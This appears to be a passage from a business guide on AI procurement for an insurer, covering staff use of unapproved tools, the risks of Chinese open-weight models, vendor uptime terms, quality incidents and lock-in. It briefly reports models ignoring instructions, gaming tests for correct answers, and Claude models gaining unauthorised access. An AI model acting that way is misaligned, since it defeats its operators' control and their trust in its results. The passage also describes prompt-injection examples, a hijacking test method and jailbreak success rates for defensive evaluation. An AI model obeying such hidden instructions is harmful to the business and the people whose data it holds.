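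### Staff who use unapproved tools

An organisation's contract with a vendor doesn't protect a letter that a doctor pastes into a personal account. Costa cites figures from the research firm Gartner showing that 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools, though not how many employees did so or how often. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches found that only 17% of organisations had technical controls to stop staff uploading confidential data to such tools, and that 86% could not see where their data went. IBM sells software for managing AI, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but the low figure for controls is consistent with other evidence. Costa describes a company that discovered $120,000 a year of AI spending that appeared on no vendor's dashboard because employees had paid by card.

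TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* notes that the preservation order may have put employers' information under a legal hold if employees had asked work questions on personal ChatGPT accounts. An insurer with zero retention on its own API account could still have had claims details in its employees' preserved chats.

Strict rules can make this worse. If the insurer bans Fable because of its 30-day retention and offers handlers only a weaker model, some may use Fable on a personal subscription, where Anthropic also keeps their chats and the insurer has no contract. Blocking uploads to public AI sites on work computers helps, but it doesn't stop a handler from photographing a letter with a phone. The insurer also needs an approved tool good enough that handlers have little reason to look for another.

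## Are cheap open-weight models safe for a business to use?

Some of the cheapest capable tools that the insurer could approve for its claims handlers run on Chinese open-weight models. Whether such a model is safe depends on several separate risks, and a step that removes one can leave the others unchanged. For example, if the insurer runs the model on its own machines, the developer never sees claimants' medical letters, but the model could still follow instructions hidden in one of them.

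| Risk | Where it arises | Extra concern with Chinese models | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leave the organisation | Any model that another company runs | China's authorities can demand data from a Chinese developer's API | Self-hosting, with outgoing connections blocked |
| Biased or hidden behaviour | Any model | Answers that repeat the Communist Party's positions | Tests in the languages and on the subjects of the job |
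| Insecure code | Any model | Politically sensitive words in a request may make the code worse | Security scans and human review of all code |
| Obedience to malicious instructions | Any model, to differing degrees | DeepSeek's 2025 models did badly in tests | Limits on what the model can do without approval |
| Legal exposure | Any model, through its licence and copyright claims | Possible bans in government work | A record of which models are in use and where |

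Data location is much less of a concern once a company runs the model itself. Two committees of the US House of Representatives want American companies to stop relying on Chinese models, but they accept that running such a model on American servers makes it much less likely that users' data will reach China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

### Models that obey the wrong person

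A model receives both its instructions and its documents as text, so it can mistake part of a document for an instruction. A dishonest claimant could write in a repair estimate that the assistant should approve the claim and email the customer list to an outside address. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, and it harms the business that runs the model. In jailbreaking, the user gets the model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. This mostly harms other people, though it can also embarrass a company whose public chatbot gives dangerous advice.

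In September 2025, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published tests comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.

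How much a twelvefold difference matters depends on the starting rate and on what the model can do. Suppose ten of the insurer's 100,000 monthly files contain hidden instructions, and an American model follows them 5% of the time. The insurer would then suffer one successful attack every two months, or six a month with a model 12 times as likely to follow them. If the model can only write summaries, each successful attack produces a misleading half-page that a handler may notice. If it can also pay claims, each one costs money, so requiring a person to approve every payment may protect the insurer more than changing models.

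Newer Chinese models have done much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, describes how its hijacking test works:

1. The model acts as an agent in a simulated office, with tools for handling invented emails, calendar entries and documents.
2. Testers hide an attack in one of these. Each attack tries to make the agent carry out one of four malicious tasks.
3. On a practice set, the testers try 31 publicly known attacks and keep the one that works best for each task and hiding place.
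4. They run the chosen attacks on fresh cases and count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted.

None of these attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the proprietary American ones. This harder test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, so its ranking of the models is rough.

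The comparison also favours the proprietary models because CAISI tested them with their vendors' filters switched on, as customers get them. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers with no added filters, because an organisation that downloads a model gets none. The insurer could narrow the gap by adding its own filters, but this would take staff time. CAISI warns that the three open-weight models may behave differently when accessed through a hosting firm or the developer's API.

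These tests provide less evidence about American open-weight models. In 2025 CAISI counted gpt-oss among its American models, and its group averages do not show how gpt-oss did alone, so they cannot separate the effect of publishing the weights from that of Chinese development. Results varied widely among Chinese models, which suggests that how a developer trains its models matters more than its nationality.

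Reports also continue to cite old results. A June report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, states in the present tense that DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions, but the figure describes a model that was then a year old. CAISI's May evaluation of its successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, covered ability and cost but not hijacking.

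### Refusals, and models that ignore their own users

GLM-5.2's refusals were uneven. CAISI gave it 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and it refused most of them even when the testers added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software without the malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. Anyone with a model's published weights can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, so refusal rates apply only to unaltered copies.

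An insurer that uses a model to summarise claims can mostly ignore these refusal rates, because its handlers have no reason to ask for help with a cyberattack. Whether the model follows instructions matters more. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, and found that it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the same tests. Anthropic's July disclosure of unauthorised access by Claude models showed that proprietary models have this fault too. Both kinds of model need narrow permissions and a log of their actions.

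### What attackers gain

Many of the strongest warnings about Chinese models concern what criminals can do with them, and the insurer faces those criminals whichever model it buys. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's model on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no alarms, so the result applies mainly to small, badly protected companies.

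Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against Claude.

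Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which loses sales when companies switch to GLM, so their figures on safeguards call for some caution. Their main point about the model's ability is better supported, because CAISI separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. They also acknowledge that defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

### Biased answers and hidden behaviour

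In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That December, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions and measured the average percentage of the Party's talking points that its answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

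The language of the question therefore matters a great deal, and a company that uses Kimi for customer service in Chinese should test it in Chinese, because an English test would be falsely reassuring. A French insurer would have to run its own test, because CAISI did not test in French. This bias would rarely affect summaries of burst-pipe claims, since few of them mention Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. It would matter much more to a news publisher, a school or a company that screens customers for political risk.

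CNAS says that Chinese models' ideological alignment deepens with every release. CAISI's scores only weakly support this, because Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, which came out some five months earlier. The two models also come from different developers, so comparing them cannot show a trend within either developer's releases. CAISI tested only for the Chinese Communist Party's positions, so it would not have found other slants that an American model may have.

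Hidden behaviour is harder to test for than bias. In principle, a developer could train a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular phrase or date, and then do something harmful. An ordinary test would miss this unless it happened to include the trigger. CAISI's published evaluations report no such behaviour in DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM, but they were not designed to look for it.

A business cannot tell whether an open-weight model is safe by inspecting its weights, because nobody can reliably work out a model's behaviour from billions of numbers. But anyone can test the model for as long as they like, and the file does not change between tests. The buyer of a proprietary model has even less to inspect and trusts the developer's character and the law that binds it. That may be a sensible reason to prefer an American or European vendor.

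### Insecure code

Any model can write code with security holes, so companies that use AI to write software need scans and human review whichever model they choose. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found an additional problem with the quality of code written in response to requests that mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers politically sensitive. The House committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code in response to such requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

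The effect could be unintentional, because training a model to react to certain subjects may also worsen its work on requests that happen to mention them. Either way, the code looks normal to the programmer.

A company can test for itself whether a model writes less secure code for some customers than for others. It could give the model several hundred ordinary coding requests twice, changing only a detail such as whether the customer is a charity in Tibet or one in Switzerland, and use security software to count the answers with serious flaws in each set. If 20% of the Swiss answers had a serious flaw, about 300 requests of each kind would usually be enough to detect a rise to 30% in the Tibetan answers. Detecting a rise to 22% would take about 6,500 of each.

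Comparing the sets shows whether the wording matters, and running the same requests through an American model would show whether the effect is specific to the Chinese model. Pegatron's developer also needed more repairs with GLM than with Claude, but that study did not measure security.

### The House investigation

The fullest account of how American companies use Chinese models comes from a political inquiry. In April 2026 two Republican House committee chairmen, John Moolenaar (Select Committee on China) and Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security), wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They extended the inquiry to the food-delivery company DoorDash at the end of July, according to Prokerala's *American company faces China AI scrutiny*.

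All three companies handed over documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and security executives, and met privately with federal agencies and academics. They published their 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November.

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announces the findings, says the inquiry covered the models' origin, data and training, how companies acquire them, and whether American policy forces buyers to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones.

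Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, two and a half times as many documents as the insurer summarises in a month. This is the closest published parallel to the insurer's use, and it suggests that a Chinese open-weight model can handle this volume of work, though it does not show how many of the summaries are wrong.

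Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi. Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the origin became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. A company that had banned Chinese models could have been using one through its coding tool. The company's data would have gone wherever Anysphere ran the model, so the undisclosed origin raised questions about bias and code quality more than about Chinese access to customers' code.

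DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had tried models from six or more Chinese companies. It had authorised 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on computing and running costs for each, its threshold for more than trivial use. DoorDash said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

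Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 pages and found no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken the law. None of the companies immediately answered Smalley's questions for *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

### The committees' five findings

The committees presented the three companies as examples, not as a representative sample, and drew five conclusions:

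1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the past year.
2. Companies adopt them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The top American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.
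3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models, and American firms sell Chinese developers training data. The committees cite a Forbes estimate of $500 million a year for these sales.
4. China gives models away as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them, and has begun to charge for them.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

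The evidence for the first two findings is the strongest because it comes from the companies themselves and from public counts. Download share is a poor measure of how much work the models do, since one download can serve a single hobbyist or all of Airbnb. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, describes the same pattern, in which low prices attract users, whose adaptations improve the models and attract more users. Alibaba's Qwen had more than 100,000 derivative models by March.

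The fourth finding concerns China's intentions, which are harder to establish. The committees quote a government instruction to build an open-source AI system with "international influence". They also say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that China has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. If China restricts access, companies would keep the copies they have but miss later versions.

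The committees also found tenders in which the Chinese military asked for DeepSeek and other models, and noted that American companies use some of the same model families. This is a weak reason to avoid the models, because military use of a published model does not change a company's copy. Similarly, the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's models did not make them unsafe for European hospitals.

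### The advisory on copying from American models

Much of the third finding rests on a joint advisory about "distillation campaigns" that the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026. Distillation is the ordinary technique of training one model on another's answers. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing it without permission. They say the six developers took billions of tokens over millions of requests, used resellers and shared subscriptions to hide this, and broke American companies' terms of use. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

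Some of the dates in the advisory are puzzling. It says DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Copying to train later versions of V3 might explain this. The advisory also says Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026 and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so the copied text could have been used only in the last few weeks of training. These problems weaken the two specific claims more than the general accusation, which names six companies and describes their methods.

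The legal consequences for a business that downloads one of these models look limited so far. In the advisory, the agencies accuse the developers of breaking terms of use, but a company that only downloaded the weights never agreed to those terms. It would, however, have no indemnity if somebody sued over the model's origins. The agencies also say copying made development faster and cheaper, so cheap models may improve more slowly if American developers stop the copying.

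The agencies' advice could also affect customers of proprietary models. They urge American developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. A legitimate company that starts a large batch job on a new account might look like a copier. If the vendor mistook it for one, the company would get worse answers without an error message. An insurer planning such a job could tell its vendor beforehand.

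### Is Huawei a good comparison?

The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay for a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen argue that the problem will be worse with AI, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

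Cursor's Composer 2 is good evidence for the part of this argument about hidden origins, but the evidence on how hard models are to replace is against it. DoorDash could drop most of its Chinese models almost at once and the rest within six months, whereas phone companies had to send crews to replace hardware on towers. DoorDash has many engineers, though, and a small firm that bought its AI as part of another company's product might need longer.

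Huawei's equipment also stayed connected to Huawei for updates and repairs, and people feared that China could spy through the equipment or switch it off. A model on an American company's own servers has no such connection. The remaining risk is that the model itself behaves badly, and DoorDash could deal with that by replacing it.

Both sides of the argument have commercial interests. American developers, whom the committees consulted, would gain if companies avoided their cheapest competitors. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has dismissed the concerns and said excellent open-source models "should be used", according to an August commentary by CNAS (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, so it gains when more companies use them.

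China's side is also partisan. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who call the inquiry politically driven and warn that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is still plausible, since the chairmen themselves concede that no American alternative matched the Chinese models on price, performance and flexibility.

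### Licences, the proposed federal bar and the obstacles to a wider ban

The report's 12 recommendations include an American programme to develop open-weight models, an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product, and systematic testing of Chinese models. The committees also want to ban Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from contractors' work for the government, with a narrow process for waivers. The ban would also cover high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, such as parts of the power grid. These are proposals and do not change what a private insurer may use.

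A bar on contract work would require a software company that sells to a federal agency to know which model its programmers' coding tool runs on. The tool's name may not identify the model. Anysphere, for example, built Composer 2 by further training Moonshot's weights. The contractor would also need a rule for such adapted models, because the committees treat them as a continuing risk.

Congress has firm legal ground when it decides what the government buys. A 2018 law barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's equipment, and a federal court upheld it in 2020. A ban on private use would be harder to defend, for several reasons:

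- A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Whether that protection extends to a model's weights is untested.
- The president's emergency economic powers do not cover imports of "informational materials". In 2020 judges relied partly on this limit when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.
- The Supreme Court upheld a later law against TikTok in 2025, but it relied on the app's collection of Americans' data. A downloaded model collects none for its developer.

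A ban would also be difficult to enforce, since companies like DoorDash pay the developers nothing and the files are already on many machines. CNAS opposes both a ban and inaction, and wants direct action against China's AI developers and more evidence about the risks. Congress has been working on a milder approach. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

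Licences already create smaller legal risks. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the model's terms are close to the permissive MIT licence, except for one clause with a $10 billion threshold. The committees note that other new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Z.ai is also on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it. The list does not forbid them to use a file Z.ai has published, but a company that wants to send Z.ai technical material in return for support should ask a lawyer first.

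A business now gives up less quality by avoiding Chinese models than it did when the committees reviewed the market. In CAISI's December 2025 results, Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven of eight ability tests. Amazon's Ergo, released eleven days after the House report, trailed the leading proprietary models by only about three months more than the best Chinese open-weight model did. An insurer with American government customers might accept that loss of quality to avoid the legal question. It would still have to run its own hijacking tests before using Ergo to read claimants' letters, because a model from an American developer may also follow instructions hidden in them.

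## What quality of service can a buyer count on?

Even a model that resists hidden instructions is no use to the insurer when it is unavailable. Quality of service has five parts. Uptime is the share of time in which the service answers. Speed is how fast it answers, usually measured in tokens per second. Rate limits cap how much a customer can send in a given period. Stable behaviour means the model's answers are as good next month as they are today. Notice is the warning a vendor gives before it withdraws a model. Vendors put a good deal in writing about uptime but very little about stable behaviour.

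### What 99.5% uptime means

A 30-day month has 720 hours, so 99.5% uptime allows 3.6 hours of outage and 99.9% allows 43 minutes. The insurer could accept either for its summaries, because it can resubmit a file at noon if it fails at 10:00.

Agents are more fragile, because one failed call can stop the whole job. If each call has a 99.5% chance of success, an agent that makes 20 calls in a row and never retries will finish about 90% of the time (0.995^20 ≈ 0.905). One retry per call raises this to 99.95% if failures are independent. They aren't independent during an outage, when a call that fails at 10:00:00 will probably fail again at 10:00:05. To handle outages, the agent also has to save its progress so that it can resume later.

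### What vendors promise in writing

A vendor's service level agreement (SLA) sets out its uptime promise and what it owes customers if it falls short. Anthropic gives ordinary API customers only "best-effort availability", according to its *Service tiers*. Its Priority Tier has a 99.5% uptime target, but Anthropic no longer sells it, and customers who still have it can't use it for newer models such as Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1. OpenAI promises 99.9% uptime on its Scale Tier, which is for large customers who buy capacity on one version of a model for at least 30 days. Mistral promises 99.5%, but only on its most expensive tier, according to its *Priority Tier*.

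The large cloud companies make promises to ordinary customers too. The table compares AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), which covers the AWS service that sells AI models, with Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* and Microsoft's (2025) terms for models on Azure. The credits are percentages of the month's bill for that service.

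| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime promised | 99.9% in each region | 99.5%, or 95% for some short-lived models | 99.9%, only for models that Azure sells directly |
| How it counts failures | Average share of requests that fail in each five minutes | Only periods of five minutes or more with over 5% of requests failing | Average share of requests that fail in each minute |
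| Credit below the promise | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Credit below 99% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Credit below 95% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Deadline for claims | End of the second billing cycle after the incident | 30 days | 60 days |

An insurer that buys Claude through AWS therefore gets an uptime promise that Anthropic doesn't give on its own API.

The credits are small. If the insurer spends $8,000 a month and the service is down for eight hours, uptime is 98.9% and each of the three companies would owe it a $2,000 credit on a later bill. That would pay handlers to write about 130 summaries by hand at $15 each, but nearly 5,000 files arrive on a working day. Under all three agreements, the credit is the customer's only remedy.

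How each company counts failures can matter more than the uptime percentage it promises. If 4% of requests failed throughout a month, Google would record no downtime under its definition and owe the insurer nothing, while AWS and Microsoft would record 96% uptime and owe a 25% credit. An agent that makes 20 calls per job with no retries would finish only 44% of its jobs that month.

AWS and Microsoft count minutes without requests as fully available. If the insurer sends its files in a two-hour window each night and the service fails for one whole window, the insurer loses a thirtieth of its month's work. Measured uptime is still 99.7%, and the credit is $800.

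A customer has to claim the credit and supply evidence. AWS requires the customer's request logs and the availability figure for every affected five-minute interval. *The Azure OpenAI SLA and support plans*, by Redress Compliance, a consultancy that negotiates with Microsoft for buyers, describes two customers who had not gathered the paperwork when the deadline passed. Redress gives a later deadline for Azure claims than Microsoft's own 60 days, so 60 days is the safer limit to work to.

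### Speed and limits on volume

Redress reviewed between 12 and 18 Azure contracts in 2024 and 2025. It says every incident that did measurable damage was a slowdown in a service that stayed available, which an uptime promise doesn't cover. Redress sells help with negotiating such terms, but Microsoft indeed makes no promise about speed on Azure's standard tier. It sets speed targets only on two more expensive options, one billed per token at a higher rate and one that reserves capacity by the hour. Microsoft's target for GPT-5.5 on the per-token option is more than 100 tokens per second 99% of the time. Customers with reserved capacity get a 10% credit if Microsoft misses its target.

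Even these targets leave out part of the wait. Google promises customers with reserved capacity 60 tokens per second for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would produce the insurer's 400-token summary in about seven seconds. But Google measures speed only from the first token after the model has finished thinking, and it uses the median request, so half of requests can be slower. The promise covers three models, all from the 2.5 family, although Gemini 4 is now on sale. OpenAI offers speed guarantees mostly to larger customers with negotiated contracts, an employee said in the forum thread *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*.

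Vendors also limit how much each customer can send, to prevent misuse and to share out scarce computing power. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the company raises a customer's limits automatically as the customer builds up a history of use. A new customer with a big job may therefore reach the limits immediately. The insurer would send about 19,000 tokens a minute if it spread its files evenly over the day, and about 470,000 a minute if it sent each day's files in a single hour. The cloud companies don't count requests refused under such limits when they calculate uptime.

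A customer who needs more certainty can reserve capacity. AWS sells it for one or three months at a fixed price and sends usage above the reserved amount to its ordinary service (*Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier*, 2025). AWS targets 99.5% uptime for this tier, less than the 99.9% in its general agreement, so a buyer should ask which figure would apply to a claim.

Despite its name, an Azure reservation is only a discount for a one-month or one-year commitment, and Microsoft warns that it doesn't guarantee capacity. The customer has to set up the service first, find out whether the region has room, and only then buy the discount. A company that scales down at night to save money may not get the capacity back in the morning. Buying generously can waste money. By the third month, Redress's clients were using only 35% to 55% of what they had reserved.

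### Outages in 2026

Anthropic's API fell short of 99.5% uptime for much of 2026. Its status record shows 99.17% for the 90 days to 10 June (Anthropic (2026)), or about 18 hours of downtime, and 99.46% for the 90 days to 26 August (Anthropic (2026)), or about 12 hours. Claude for Government, a separate service, had 99.92% and 100% uptime over the same periods.

OpenAI reported availability of 99.99% for its APIs and 99.91% for ChatGPT between December 2025 and March 2026 (OpenAI (2026)). These figures are only weakly comparable with Anthropic's because they cover different months and because OpenAI averages over all its models and customer tiers, so a failure of one model barely changes the average. OpenAI warns that availability may differ for individual customers.

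Outside monitors add limited evidence because they mostly copy the vendors' own notices. Pingoru's *Claude API Outage History* (2026) lists 104 incidents from 18 March to 1 October, totalling about 40 hours. That is roughly 0.8% of the time, but over six of those hours were a delay in crediting customers' payments. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) shows that OpenAI had at least one open incident during 58% of the hours in July, 9% in August and 30% in October. These figures suggest that OpenAI's service was worse in the summer than its winter average implies, but they don't show how much worse because they also include billing faults.

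The incidents themselves give a better idea of what a customer would have noticed:

- On 28 April the Claude app was unavailable and API requests failed for 78 minutes (Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026)). That one incident used up more than a month's allowance at 99.9%.
- On 16 June users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, got an error saying that the model they had selected was at capacity, according to the monitoring service IsDown (2026).
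- On 25 July OpenAI's APIs, ChatGPT and Codex all had raised error rates, the company's fourth incident in four days (The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026)).
- Between 12 and 24 August Anthropic posted incidents on ten of 13 days. The one on 24 August affected Opus 5 and Fable 5 from 6:50 to 9:36 in Paris, when the insurer's staff would have been starting work.
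- On 29 September a fault stopped people logging in to Claude, and Anthropic told those already logged in not to log out, as reported by Schenck (2026), in *Is Claude down for you?*.

Many of Anthropic's status notices involve its newest and strongest models. Fable 5.1, for example, had errors again on 22 September (Anthropic's *Claude Status*). A buyer who uses the newest model should expect more interruptions and have an older or cheaper one tested and ready.

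### When answers get worse without an error

In August 2025, some Claude users complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the company's infrastructure, not to any change in the model.

The first problem began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version with a much longer input limit. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got many poor answers in a row while their colleagues noticed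 nothing.

The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code. The third was in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. It sometimes removed the most likely token from the list from which software picks the next token. A temporary fix from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed the fix, thinking they had solved the underlying problem.

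Anthropic took weeks to find all this. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Willison (2025) noted that the status notices also mentioned an earlier fault on Opus 4 and 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours. Anthropic says it never lowers quality to cope with demand, and in the postmortem it promised to test quality continuously on the live service.

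Customers would also have struggled to detect it. Suppose a misrouted request produced a bad summary 10% of the time instead of 5%. Even in the worst hour, the overall rate of bad summaries would have risen only from 5% to 5.8%. To be reasonably sure of seeing that difference, the insurer would have had to mark about 12,500 summaries from before the fault and another 12,500 from during it. A program that looks for Thai characters in French summaries would have found the second fault in a day.

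The cloud companies' customers were affected much less. On AWS, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic, and on Google Cloud they stayed below 0.0004%. The other two faults didn't affect either platform. The same model can therefore behave differently depending on who runs it. None of this would count against an uptime promise, because the service returned an answer every time.

### One open-weight model at different hosts

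Hosting firms have more freedom than Anthropic's cloud partners, since anyone can run published weights however they like. Three choices cause most of the differences.

A host can run a compressed copy of the model, as Pegatron did with GLM. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 cuts the memory needed to a quarter, but it also rounds the weights, so the answers may get slightly worse.

Quality also depends on the host's software, which has to arrange a conversation in the exact layout used in the model's training, set how long the model thinks, and recognise when the model calls a tool. A buyer can mistake an error in any of these for a weakness in the model. A host can also accept shorter inputs than the model allows, because long ones take up memory that could serve other customers. The insurer's 8,000-token files would fit within any host's limit, but an injury claim with years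 of medical records might not.

In August 2025 Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the same 30 competition maths problems at a range of hosts. Most scored about 93%, Amazon about 83% and Microsoft 80%. Even a large host like Microsoft was 13 points behind most others, a bigger gap than many buyers would see between two competing models. Microsoft found that its software had been ignoring the customer's setting for how hard the model should think. Moonshot now publishes a test of how reliably its Kimi K2 model calls tools on different hosts, compared with Moonshot's own API.

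Maths problems are harder than claims summaries, so the gap on the insurer's work may be smaller. The insurer could ask each host how many bits per weight it uses and how long an input it accepts. It could also run the same few hundred old claims through each host before signing, and again every month, since a host can change its settings without telling anyone.

### When a vendor withdraws a model

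Vendors retire old models to free computing power for new ones. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, while AWS promised six months on Bedrock. If the insurer tests a replacement by marking its summaries of 1,000 old claims at 20 minutes each, the work takes 333 hours, or more than four weeks for two full-time handlers. That is about half of a 60-day notice period.

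The replacement model can also need more reserved capacity. Redress calculates that a workload of 150,000 input tokens a minute needs 35 of Azure's capacity units on GPT-5 and 125 on GPT-5.5. It advises buyers to negotiate a minimum notice period and a fixed price for extra units. It also advises them to write the current speed target into the contract, because a forced move to a new model could otherwise lower the target.

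### What self-hosting changes

An insurer that runs an open-weight model itself isn't bound by a vendor's limits, and no vendor can withdraw the model or change its settings overnight. But the insurer can claim service credits only for the machines, not for the model.

Google promises 99.5% uptime for a customer's own model only if the model runs on at least two machines, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Platform Service Level Agreement (SLA)*. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Service Level Agreement* has a similar condition. If each machine works 99% of the time and the failures are independent, at least one of two is working 99.99% of the time. But each machine has to be able to carry the whole load, which would double the $31,800 monthly rent for eight of the newest chips. A bad software update would also probably break both at once.

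Staffing is the other cost. If the model crashes at 2:00 on a Saturday and nobody looks until 8:00 on Monday, the insurer loses 54 hours of service, and its uptime for the month is 92.5%. One machine and no night shift might be reasonable for summaries, which can wait until Monday, but a chatbot that takes claims from customers after a storm would need staff on call.

The insurer could run the model on its own machines and, as a cheaper backup, keep an account with a hosting firm that offers the same weights. It would pay for the hosted copy only when it used it. Its lawyers would have to approve the host's data terms in advance, and its engineers would have to test the hosted copy too, since the host may have compressed it.

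## How dependent does an organisation become on its vendor?

A backup model is useful only if the insurer can move its work there in time. Lock-in is the cost and delay of such a move, and little of it comes from the model itself. A programmer can usually point the insurer's software at a different API within a day or two. Replacing or adapting what the insurer has built, bought and learned around the first model takes longer.

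### What is hard to move

The table ranks an organisation's main ties to its vendor from easiest to hardest to undo. The delays are rough estimates because no public study has measured them across many companies.

| Tie | What moving involves | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Rewording instructions that suited the old model, then marking the new model's answers | Four to six weeks |
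| A model that the vendor fine-tuned | Training another on the same examples, because the vendor keeps the weights | Weeks, if the customer kept the examples |
| Connections to company data | Rebuilding access, permissions and logs, and repeating the legal review | One to three months |
| Agent software | Rewriting steps and tool calls that assume one vendor's tools | Up to six months |
| Staff habits | Retraining people and rebuilding the tools they made for themselves | Six months or more |
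| Bundles and spending commitments | Waiting for the contract to end, or paying two vendors | One to three years |

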